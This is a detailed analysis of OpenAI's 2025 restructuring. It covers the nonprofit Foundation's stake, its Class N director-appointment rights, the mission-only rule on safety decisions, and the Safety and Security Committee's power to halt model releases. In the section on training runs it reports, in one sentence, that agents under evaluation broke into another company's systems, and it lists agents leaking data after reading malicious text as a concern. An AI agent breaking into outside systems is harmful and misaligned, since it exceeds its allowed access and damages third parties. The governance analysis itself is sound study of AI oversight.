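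On 27 October OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. The next day both attorneys general said they would not oppose the recapitalization, subject to about twenty conditions, and Microsoft gave its consent. OpenAI acknowledged that it had made "several changes" as a result of its discussions with the two offices.

### What the nonprofit got for its stake

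In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculated that this was 19% of the company at its last completed valuation, $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion valuation then under discussion. The final stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion.

OpenAI's rising valuation explains part of the increase. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion, so the growth in the nonprofit's percentage stake accounts for at least a third of the increase. The states probably helped, since fair financial treatment was one of Jennings's aims, but nobody has published enough about the negotiations to separate the states' influence from the effect of Musk's bid.

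The nonprofit's old claim to profits above the investors' caps would have been worth more than its new 26% stake only if OpenAI became extremely rich. If OpenAI does only moderately well, investors would never have reached their caps, and the nonprofit is far better off with the new stake. As an example of extreme success, Obsolete cites assumptions by the economist Anton Korinek that imply OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit most of the rest.

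The right to control OpenAI also has a monetary value, which Zvi Mowshowitz put at 20% to 40% of the company's equity, not counting the profits above the caps. The nonprofit should not have received that full amount, because it kept the power to appoint directors. But it lost direct management of the business, and OpenAI has not published a value for that loss.

### How far the states changed the outcome

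The following comparison draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's account of the three arrangements.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full management control | Votes of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors and can remove them; can halt releases on safety grounds |
| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | No, balanced against other interests | On safety and security issues only |
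| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reported 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | By default, the company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

The result is much better for the nonprofit than the December plan. The states were not solely responsible for the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, because OpenAI was reportedly considering a similar power in February 2025 and had promised it by 15 May. Their influence is clearer on safety. In May, OpenAI's lawyers were still describing an ordinary PBC, with directors who balance the mission against profit. By October, the company's charter had the mission-only rule, which the Delaware Department of Justice lists among the conditions for its consent.

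However, measuring the agreement against the December plan favors OpenAI, because OpenAI chose that plan. Compared with the previous structure, the nonprofit lost management control, the right to govern AGI, and the mission's priority on matters other than safety and security. Legal experts told Obsolete that the law should have required OpenAI to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission, a harder test than improving on its own first proposal. Obsolete concluded that the decision was political. Allies of the San Francisco coalition later asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project.

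The reversal also weakens OpenAI's original case for ending nonprofit control. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment even though the nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors. Investors evidently cared more about uncapped stock than about who appointed the board, or thought this form of control would not hurt them much.

The December plan would have made Altman answerable to a board chosen by investors instead of a charity's board, and investors can also dismiss a chief executive. Under the October result, he answers to directors chosen by the nonprofit. This protects the mission if those directors are independent of him. Not For Private Gain warned that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the main effect is to strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had noted in February that companies commonly use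 special voting rights to entrench their founders.

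## October 2025: the control shares and the duties of the company's directors

OpenAI filed OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 28 October 2025. The certificate, which is the company's founding document, created the Class N stock through which the Foundation appoints the company's directors. It overrides the bylaws, and a court can set aside acts that violate it.

The main Class N rights also appear in the memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General (2025) and the Foundation, dated the day before. OpenAI can amend the certificate with the required internal votes, but ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both the Attorney General's office and the Foundation.

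### Sole power to appoint, shared power to remove

Class N shares carry voting rights rather than a financial stake. OpenAI says all its equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock", which shares proportionally in the company's value, and the Foundation's 26% stake at closing was in this stock. The number of Class N shares hardly matters because the voting right belongs to the class. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post from an incorporation agent, counted 17,870,000,001 authorized common shares and 5,517,192,706 preferred shares in the 30-page certificate, but did not divide them by class. The last share in the common total may be a single Class N share, which would be enough to carry the right.

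Paragraph 2 of the California agreement gives the Foundation's board "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It also gives the board the power to remove them, but does not describe that power as "sole". The summary in Delaware News (2025), the state's news site, has the same difference in wording.

Stockholders other than the nonprofit can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites Article V of the certificate, a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove a director, though the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, when one class of stock elects a director, ordinarily only that class can remove the director without cause. OpenAI therefore seems to have given its investors more power to remove directors than the law requires, presumably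 to reassure them.

A two-thirds vote is hard to reach while the Foundation owns a large stake. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have had to support it at the October 2025 stakes, and about 87% would have to at the estimated stakes of autumn 2026. Reaching 87% would require the support of both Microsoft and SoftBank, along with about three-quarters of the shares held by other investors.

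Even if investors voted to remove a director, they could not choose the replacement, because only the Foundation appoints directors. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors a year, and the Foundation could replace them with people who hold similar views. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors would target directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The threat of removal might make some directors more cautious, but investors could not use it to gain a majority on the board.

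This removal power is new, and it slightly weakens the nonprofit, because investors in the old partnership could not vote directors out. The right to appoint directors is mostly an authority the nonprofit already had. But the nonprofit no longer manages the company directly. In November 2023 its directors dismissed Altman by their own vote. The Foundation's board would now need the company's board to dismiss him, and if the company's directors refused, it would have to replace them and rely on their successors. As long as nearly the same people sit on both boards, the extra step may take less than a day. It still changes the legal duties they owe when they vote, because they would be acting as directors of a for-profit company.

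### Six acts that need the Foundation's written approval

Paragraph 7 of the California agreement, which quotes much of the certificate, lists six things the company cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval:

1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines.
2. Amend any part of Article III of the certificate, which states the mission.
3. Agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" (in most venture-backed companies, a merger or sale that hands control to someone else) or a sale of material assets.
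4. Issue more Class N shares.
5. Issue or create stock that can vote on the election of directors, or give existing stock that vote, with an exception for some Class B common stock.
6. Amend the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N.

The fifth item has a puzzling exception that lets the company authorize more Class B shares, and issue them in acquisitions, without asking the Foundation. OpenAI would need this exception only if Class B shares had some vote on the election of directors, yet the Foundation's power to appoint directors is supposed to be exclusive. Class B holders may need a nominal vote in elections to take part in removals, since Delaware law ties removal to the right to vote in elections. Or their vote might take effect only if Class N disappeared. Either explanation would fit the word "sole", but the text quoted in the agreement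 does not settle the question.

Together the six approvals protect the Foundation's position. The fourth, fifth and sixth stop the company from creating a rival to Class N or rewriting that class's rights. The third would have applied to the merger with Anthropic that the nonprofit's directors discussed in November 2023, had it taken the form of a sale or a change of control. Not For Private Gain places the mission-only rule in Article III along with the mission's wording, so the second approval covers both. The company's directors therefore can't repeal that rule by themselves.

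The list leaves out most of what a chief executive does. Altman does not need the Foundation's written approval under paragraph 7 to hire or dismiss executives, set budgets, sign contracts for computing power, lobby governments or sell ordinary shares. Some of those decisions may limit later boards more than an amendment to the guidelines would. For example, a company that has committed to enormous spending on data centers has to keep revenue growing to pay for them, so a director who wants to delay a product will face pressure not to.

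Under the old structure, the nonprofit could decide any of these matters through the general partner it owned, so the approval rights are narrower than what it had. Their one advantage over general authority is that the company must get the Foundation's written consent, which leaves a record and makes it harder for the executives to present the directors with a finished deal. The states also receive notice before the Foundation consents to some of these changes.

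All six rights and the appointment right last only as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under paragraph 2, the decision whether to give up the stock, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the Foundation's directors. California did not reserve a veto over that decision.

The directors could not freely give the shares away, because Paragraph 5 requires them to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", and a court could treat surrendering control for nothing as a breach of that duty. A sale to investors for a large sum would be harder to judge, since the directors could present the proceeds as money for curing diseases. Not For Private Gain argued in April 2025 that no price could make up for lost control, but a board that disagreed could argue its case in court.

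The Foundation's accounts might not show much of a loss if it gave up its Class N shares, the only asset that lets it govern OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation's entire reported interest in the company at the end of 2025 consisted of equity and share rights. That total seems to include no separate value for control, although Zvi Mowshowitz had valued control at 20% to 40% of the company's equity. Directors who thought of the Foundation mainly as an endowment could therefore undervalue the Class N shares.

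### What new stock and a public offering would change

New shares dilute the Foundation's stake but not its right to appoint directors, because they are not Class N shares and give their holders no power to choose directors unless the Foundation approves it.

The table below covers the two funding rounds of 2026 and a hypothetical public offering, assuming that each valuation includes the new money, investors pay in full, and the Foundation neither buys nor sells shares. It leaves out stock that OpenAI issues to employees, which would lower the percentages further.

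| Event | Foundation's stake | Value of the stake | Directors the Foundation appoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recapitalization, October 2025, at $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion | All |
| $122 billion of new stock at $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion | All |
| $20 billion of new stock at $1.25 trillion | 21.9% | $274 billion | All |
| Imaginary offering of 10% new stock at the same share price | 19.7% | $274 billion | All |

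The 22.3% is a little below the 23% that Microsoft's reported stake implies, perhaps because SoftBank made its last payment after the date of Microsoft's figure.

The Foundation's percentage of OpenAI can fall while the dollar value of its stake rises. When investors buy new shares at a fair price, they add as much to the company as their shares are worth, so the Foundation's stake doesn't lose value on the day of the sale. However, the Foundation gives up part of the later growth. If OpenAI reached $5 trillion without issuing any more shares, a 26% stake would be worth $1.3 trillion and a 19.7% stake about $985 billion, before counting the warrant.

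Dilution weakens the Foundation's control in one small way, because its ordinary shares help it defeat a vote to remove a director. With the Foundation at 19.7%, its opponents would need about 83% of the remaining shares to win such a vote, which is less than 90% but still a very large majority.

A public offering is not one of the six acts that need written approval, as long as the company sells ordinary shares that carry no votes in director elections. The Foundation could stop such an offering only through the directors it appoints or by refusing a change that the offering required.

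OpenAI has been preparing for an initial public offering since at least the spring of 2026. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, on 22 May, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. It announced the filing on 8 June, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," according to Bonifacic (2026), *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. The company had not set a date and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), *OpenAI files for IPO*.

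In September Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" and moved the window for OpenAI's IPO to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). SmartAsset linked the delay to concerns about the safety of more capable systems. In November Brockman said he believed the company would be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. By 1 December the IPO was expected in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

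The prospectus was still confidential in early December 2026. SEC rules require OpenAI to publish it at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Until then, outsiders cannot see what voting rights the new stockholders would get, or how OpenAI describes the Foundation's control as a risk to them.

Bargaining before a public offering could threaten the Foundation's control more than dilution does. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI lowered the target for its private round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than expected. There is no evidence that the Foundation's rights deterred them. But if public investors demanded some say over directors as a condition of buying, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to grant it, possibly under the same pressure to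 raise money that led to the December 2024 restructuring plan.

A listing would also give more practical importance to paragraph 15 of the California agreement, which requires a majority of the directors to be independent. The main American exchanges usually require this of listed companies too, but they exempt a company in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors, as the Foundation probably would.

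### The mission and the missing word "safely"

The Foundation's certificate of incorporation states its legal purpose, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and not to serve "the private gain of any person". Paragraph 3 of the California agreement requires the company to have the same mission, and the company's certificate states that mission as its public benefit.

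The Foundation and OpenAI Group state their mission in the same words, but the company has a weaker legal obligation to pursue it. The mission limits what the Foundation may lawfully do, and the Foundation's directors cannot balance it against anyone's profits. For the company's directors, it is ordinarily one consideration among several.

The nonprofit kept its mission through the recapitalization, but the California text does not guarantee it permanently. It provides that the mission in the Foundation's certificate "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which fixes the wording at the closing date. The written approvals in paragraph 7 concern changes to the company's certificate, not the Foundation's, though general charity law would limit any later attempt by the Foundation to replace its purpose.

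The dispute over the word "safely" comes from OpenAI's tax filings. Form 990, the annual return, asks charities to "briefly describe" their mission, and OpenAI's answer in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 omits the word. The form came out in November 2025, just after the recapitalization. Ebrahim writes in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that OpenAI's earlier wording also included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

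The programmer Simon Willison collected the mission lines from the filings for 2016 to 2024. Willison (2026) wrote that the line has "actual legal weight" because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. A charity that described one mission to the IRS and pursued another could indeed have trouble. But the line does not amend the certificate, and the purpose quoted from the certificate in April 2025 did not contain "safely" either, so the new line is closer to the legal text than the old one was.

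So the deletion removed no legal duty, though it may reflect OpenAI's priorities or who filled in the form. The removal of the other phrase, about being unconstrained by a need for financial return, is arguably more revealing. A nonprofit that controls a company with conventional stockholders can hardly make that claim, and most of the difference between the 2019 and 2025 structures is in how much the need for financial return may influence decisions.

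The OpenAI Charter, which is separate from both certificates, sets out principles on sharing benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. As Not For Private Gain describes it, the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another developer and start helping it if that developer shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and is about to reach AGI first. Paragraph 4 of the California agreement requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that this was "one of the key concessions that we got".

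This seems a modest concession, since OpenAI had already published the Charter. But the December 2024 plan had not mentioned the Charter, and the states required the reorganized company to keep it as a statement of principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed the clause but noted that the promise to stop and assist would have to be in the company's certificate to be legally binding, and it isn't there.

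### How the mission-only rule changes the balance

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law sets the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. OpenAI summarized it in May 2025 as having to consider "the interests of both shareholders and the mission". The duty is easily met, because directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest breach it only if no person of sound judgment would approve their decision.

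The mission-only rule replaces that balance for one category of decisions. Paragraph 8 of the California agreement describes a provision in the company's certificate that requires the board to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The paragraph cites section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a certificate depart from the usual rules on how a board exercises its powers.

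Suppose OpenAI's engineers find that a new model, ready for release, has a weakness that would help users break into computer networks. Fixing it would take three months and cost $5 billion in revenue. The directors of an ordinary PBC could lawfully wait for the fix, or release the model at once if they had considered the risk and judged the money more important. Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI's directors cannot count the loss to stockholders as a reason to release it.

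However, a director could still use the same $5 billion to argue from the mission. They might say that OpenAI needs the revenue to pay for safety research, or that a three-month delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Neither argument appeals to stockholders' interests. OpenAI used similar reasoning to justify the restructuring, and the Charter gives it some support, since technical leadership is one of its principles. A skeptical director could reply by citing the Charter's promise to stop competing. Because the rule restricts only the directors' reasons, a board that wants to release a model can usually find a permissible one.

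The rule still protects a director who votes for delay from a stockholder's complaint that she ignored the company's profits. It also forces advocates of release to explain how release would help humanity, and a weak explanation in the minutes could embarrass them later. A chief executive who argues mainly from quarterly revenue would be asking the board to violate the company's certificate.

The rule is narrower than the 2019 documents, which put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain argued in its follow-up letter of May 2025 that the new company's certificate could depart from the ordinary PBC duties, much as the old operating agreement had. If so, OpenAI and the states could have written a broader rule but settled on one limited to safety and security. The provision goes further than what OpenAI had proposed that May, but not as far as the structure in force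 until October 2025.

Altman's dismissal in November 2023 shows how much the reduction could matter. The directors who removed him owed their duties to a charity and could ignore the effect on investors' shares. According to WilmerHale, they acted because of a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety.

If the company's directors faced the same facts under the 2025 certificate, they would first have to decide which duty applied. Misleading the board about a safety review would clearly raise a safety issue, but misleading it about colleagues or a product launch might not. If the directors treated Altman's candor as an ordinary management question, they would have to weigh the stockholders' interests, and in November 2023 the investors overwhelmingly wanted him back.

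The company's directors could still lawfully dismiss Altman, because the balancing duty gives them wide latitude. If they refused to act, the Foundation's directors could decide to replace them, considering only the mission. But Altman's defenders would have a respectable legal argument in the company's boardroom that they did not have before.

### Who could sue over a breach

Under Section 367 of the corporation law, only stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares, alone or as a group, can sue over the PBC balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% or $2 million worth of stock.

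At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 2% stake in OpenAI is worth about $25 billion. The Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank each own enough to sue, and a group of employees or smaller investors might reach the threshold together. After a public offering, anyone with $2 million of shares could qualify. A wealthy critic or an advocacy group could quickly buy that much, so an offering would greatly increase the number of possible plaintiffs.

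Section 367 might not govern a suit over the mission-only rule. The section restricts who can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and the rule removes balancing from safety decisions. A small stockholder could argue that she was enforcing the certificate and so did not need 2% of the shares. The company would reply that the dispute still concerned the directors' duties under the PBC statute. A court would have little to guide it because of the lack of reported cases, which Not For Private Gain had pointed out.

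Few stockholders with billions of dollars in OpenAI would want to sue its directors for giving too much weight to stockholders' financial interests. Of the large holders, only the Foundation has a legal purpose that gives it a reason to object, and it can act more quickly by replacing the directors than by going to court. If the Foundation's own directors approved of the breach, or were the same people who had committed it, the Foundation would be unlikely to do either.

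Members of the public cannot sue as beneficiaries of the mission, because section 365 provides that a PBC's directors owe no duty to anyone on account of an interest in its public benefit. An injured person might have an ordinary claim for a defective product, but that claim would not depend on what the directors considered. The two attorneys general are therefore responsible for most of the enforcement.

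Any plaintiff would also need evidence of the directors' motives. Board minutes are private, and directors who take legal advice are unlikely to write down that they released a model to make money. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require records, made at the time, showing that the Safety and Security Committee had considered only the mission in important decisions. The agreement requires the company to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In autumn 2026 the first report was due soon, and Not For Private Gain (2026) set out what it should contain so that outsiders could judge whether OpenAI was keeping to the arrangement. A public report could at least describe how the board applied the rule, though OpenAI would be describing its own conduct.

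### Who decides that a matter concerns safety

The mission-only rule applies only to "safety and security issues". Paragraph 8 does not define that phrase, but specifies that it includes "all actions and decisions" that members of the Safety and Security Committee take in that role, and the company board's own decisions on the same matters.

In other cases, the company's directors have to decide whether the question before them is a safety issue. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon plainly is. The answer is less clear for the share of computing power that goes to safety research, a change that makes ChatGPT more flattering and more popular, or the dismissal of an executive who objected to a launch. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company might oppose a safety law because it would cost money.

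Altman has an advantage here that does not depend on any clause, because directors usually learn about a decision from papers that management has prepared. Management may present the decision as a product launch or a budget item, and the rule can affect a director's vote only if she recognizes that it raises a safety question. She can insist that it does, but if enough colleagues disagree, the ordinary balance applies unless a court later rules otherwise.

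The committee offers a way around this problem, because the mission-only rule covers any matter the committee acts on, however management has labeled it. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. Its members don't first have to persuade Altman or the company's board that the rule applies, but they do have to learn of a risk early enough and choose to act.

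## The Safety and Security Committee and what it can stop

Under the agreements with the two states, the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model even if the chief executive wants to release it. OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after reinstating Altman as chief executive, and he was initially a member.

### From an advisory panel to an oversight committee

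The first committee had nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five were OpenAI employees, including Jakub Pachocki, by then the chief scientist, and the heads of security and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024). Altman and five people who worked under him therefore held six of the nine seats. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

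Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, had just resigned, accusing the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) suggested that such criticism could bring scrutiny of Altman's place on the committee, where he would help review decisions that he and his subordinates had made.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee in August (OpenAI, 2024).

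After the 90-day review, the committee recommended independent oversight of safety, and the board adopted the recommendation, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September. Kolter became chair, and Altman, Taylor and the staff members left the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, whereas before it could only advise.

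| Date | Directors on the committee | Staff members | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman | Five | Recommend |
| August 2024 | The same four, with Nakasone and Kolter | Five | Recommend |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None | Oversee safety and delay releases |
| October 2025 | The same four | None | Require mitigations and halt releases |

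No regulator had ordered the September 2024 change, which came about three weeks before Jennings opened her review. The board had chosen to give the committee its power and could have taken it back.

D'Angelo was the only one of the committee's four members in October 2025 who had taken part in dismissing Altman in 2023. Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The other three members sat on both, so they could find themselves reviewing the safety of a product whose budget and launch plans they had already approved.

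### The approval right and the power to halt

Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the committee's position. Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the Foundation and preserves the authority it received on 15 September 2024 through a unanimous written consent, a resolution that all the directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. The memorandum quotes one part of that resolution, which makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, with respect to model "development and deployment".

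Paragraph 9 also requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee needs this contract because it no longer belongs to the organization that runs the business, and a controlling stockholder's committee ordinarily has no right to give the company orders. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract or replace the company's directors.

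The strength of the approval right depends on what happens when the committee does nothing. If the company needs approval before a release, it has to hold the model while the committee deliberates, and Altman has to persuade the members. If the committee can only object, the release goes ahead unless the members notice a problem in time and agree to act.

It is unclear from the word "effective" which of these the contract provides. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but OpenAI has not published a record of that practice.

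Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution was public as of September 2026. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the resolution. It repeated the request in its September 2026 update and wrote that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the approval right, including whether it was still in place. Paragraph 9 requires OpenAI to promptly send Bonta the contract and any material amendments, so his office should know what the committee can approve. OpenAI may have reasons to keep the committee's deliberations confidential, but a contract stating which decisions need the committee's approval would probably reveal little about any model.

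Paragraph 11, which is clearer, lets the committee order the company to reduce a model's risks, up to "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. These thresholds are presumably those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities a model has and what safeguards it needs. Under the framework, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

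Altman therefore cannot overcome a committee objection just by showing that a model passed the company's tests. The members may think the tests missed something or that OpenAI set the threshold too high. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained the same commitment and described the committee as "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

Paragraph 11 mostly confirms an existing power. It states that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, and it introduces the point about risk thresholds with "for the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe is already true.

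### Training runs and internal deployment

A model can do damage before its release, during training, testing or internal use. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A committee that could act only when the company proposed a release would have been too late to prevent the attack.

There is a good textual case that the committee's authority begins while a model is still being developed. Paragraph 9 covers "development" as well as deployment, and development plainly includes training. The approval right applies to the company's safety and security actions "as described above", which seems to refer to both development and deployment. Paragraph 11 mentions halting a release as one of the mitigations the committee may require, and it does not limit the others to models that are about to be released.

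OpenAI's policies support this reading. The Preparedness Framework in force when the parties signed the agreement covers internally deployed models, and it requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. A committee that oversees safety practices in development should at least be able to insist that the company follow this policy. OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, that policy applies largely to externally deployed models, but it came out too late to show much about what the parties meant in October 2025.

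The company could answer that "overseeing and reviewing" a process does not include ordering people to stop it. Paragraph 11 expressly lets the committee halt only a release, and "up to and including" may mark the most drastic measure available. If so, the committee cannot stop a training run. This reading also fits what OpenAI said in September 2024, when it described briefings on "major model releases" and authority to delay a release but did not mention any power to cancel training.

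The broader reading fits safeguards better, because a requirement to isolate a test environment or monitor agents is naturally a mitigation measure. It could also amount to a pause, since the company would have to wait until the safeguard was ready. It is much less certain that the committee could stop a training run altogether after the company had installed every safeguard it asked for. The contract might settle this.

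The text is also unclear about models already in use. "Halting the release" most naturally means preventing a release, but withdrawing a dangerous product could count as a mitigation. The committee receives reports on monitoring after release, which would be of limited use if it could not act on the problems they revealed.

When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in autumn 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described it as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". This description makes it harder for the company to argue that training and internal use fall outside the committee's remit, but it does not establish that the committee can stop them.

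What counts as "safety and security" is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A military contract might affect how people use a model without changing the model, and OpenAI has not published a definition that would show whether such a contract needs approval.

### Decisions outside the committee's reach

The committee cannot dismiss Altman or replace the company's directors if they refuse to dismiss him. A member who concluded that Altman's conduct was the main safety problem could halt a release or demand changes, but would need other directors' votes to remove him.

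The agreement also doesn't let the committee choose the head of a safety team, set that team's budget or decide its share of computing power. The committee might be able to require more testing as a mitigation, which would force the company to spend more on it. But Altman and his managers decide who does the work and which other projects compete for their time. Those choices can affect what the committee finds out and how safe the model is by the time it is reviewed.

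The power to halt a release is also hard to use repeatedly. Each use costs the company revenue and strains the members' relations with colleagues whose cooperation they need for the next review. A milder measure, such as a short delay for more tests, will often seem more reasonable, and usually it probably is. But a series of such delays would not show whether the committee was willing to reject a model the company badly wanted to sell.

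### How the committee learns of risks

Most of the committee's information comes from the company it oversees. Under arrangements OpenAI described in 2024, company leaders brief members on safety evaluations for major releases. Members also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and meet representatives of the safety and security teams.

Those meetings may be more useful than the formal briefings, because the people who ran a test can explain a result that a summary leaves out. But employees who contradict their managers in front of the committee take a risk. Safety complaints could also reach the committee through the anonymous hotline that the board created in March 2024, provided that someone passes them on.

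Paragraph 10 of the California agreement gives Kolter the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, but not to vote. He receives all the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee's other three members already had this access as company directors, so the right mainly keeps Kolter, the only member who sits solely on the nonprofit's board, from knowing less than they do.

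The right to observe the company's board meetings does not help if executives keep that board uninformed. Helen Toner testified that the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, so an observer at its meetings would not have known about the launch beforehand either. To learn what the board has not been told, the committee must question staff or commission its own tests. The agreement does not explicitly give the committee the right to do either, though its duty to review safety practices would justify questioning staff.

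Outside experts could give the members a second opinion. In May 2024 OpenAI promised to consult specialists, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to support the committee's work. The California agreement does not require the committee to have outside experts. It lets Bonta hire them at the Foundation's expense when he reviews certain major corporate changes, but does not guarantee the committee the same when it reviews a model.

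### Kolter's account of two delays

Five days after the recapitalization closed, the Associated Press published an interview with Kolter, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

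Kolter's concerns included agents that leak data after reading malicious text, theft of the numerical weights that determine a model's behavior, help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and harm to users' mental health. His list suggests that the committee considers more than catastrophes. This broad scope also adds to the work of its four members, who have other jobs.

Kolter disclosed more when he testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also led to delays. Kolter said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

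His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee regularly reviews models before release, as one would expect if the company needed its approval. But he did not identify the models, and the public does not know how long the delays lasted or what the company changed. It is also unclear whether either formal request came after October 2025, so the two delays do not show that the agreements made the committee more willing to act.

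The committee had not publicly disclosed an outright halt before July 2026. Kolter described the two formal interventions as things the committee "requested", although paragraph 11 lets it "require" mitigations. The difference has no practical effect if the company always agrees to requests. But the lack of pushback might mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays management could easily accept. If the committee blocked a model's release over Altman's objection, that would be better evidence of its independence.

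### Part-time directors and borrowed staff

Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that part-time directors alone could not effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees. It called for the committee to have full-time staff and consulting experts. Nathan Calvin, a signatory of the statement and general counsel of the policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

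By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people for its grants and general operations but still had no chief executive. The committee may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed. If so, OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by describing it.

Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). Their teams build guardrails, test for dangerous capabilities, research alignment and investigate problems. A committee with access to these teams does not need to duplicate their work, and a few independent employees could not do so.

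But independent staff could do a smaller, very important job. They could read the raw test results, compare them with management's summary, follow up on earlier incidents and tell the members which questions to ask. Company employees could do this too, but their pay and promotion would depend on the managers whose summaries they were checking.

Taylor came closest to answering the criticism when he testified in the same trial. Not For Private Gain recounts that a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

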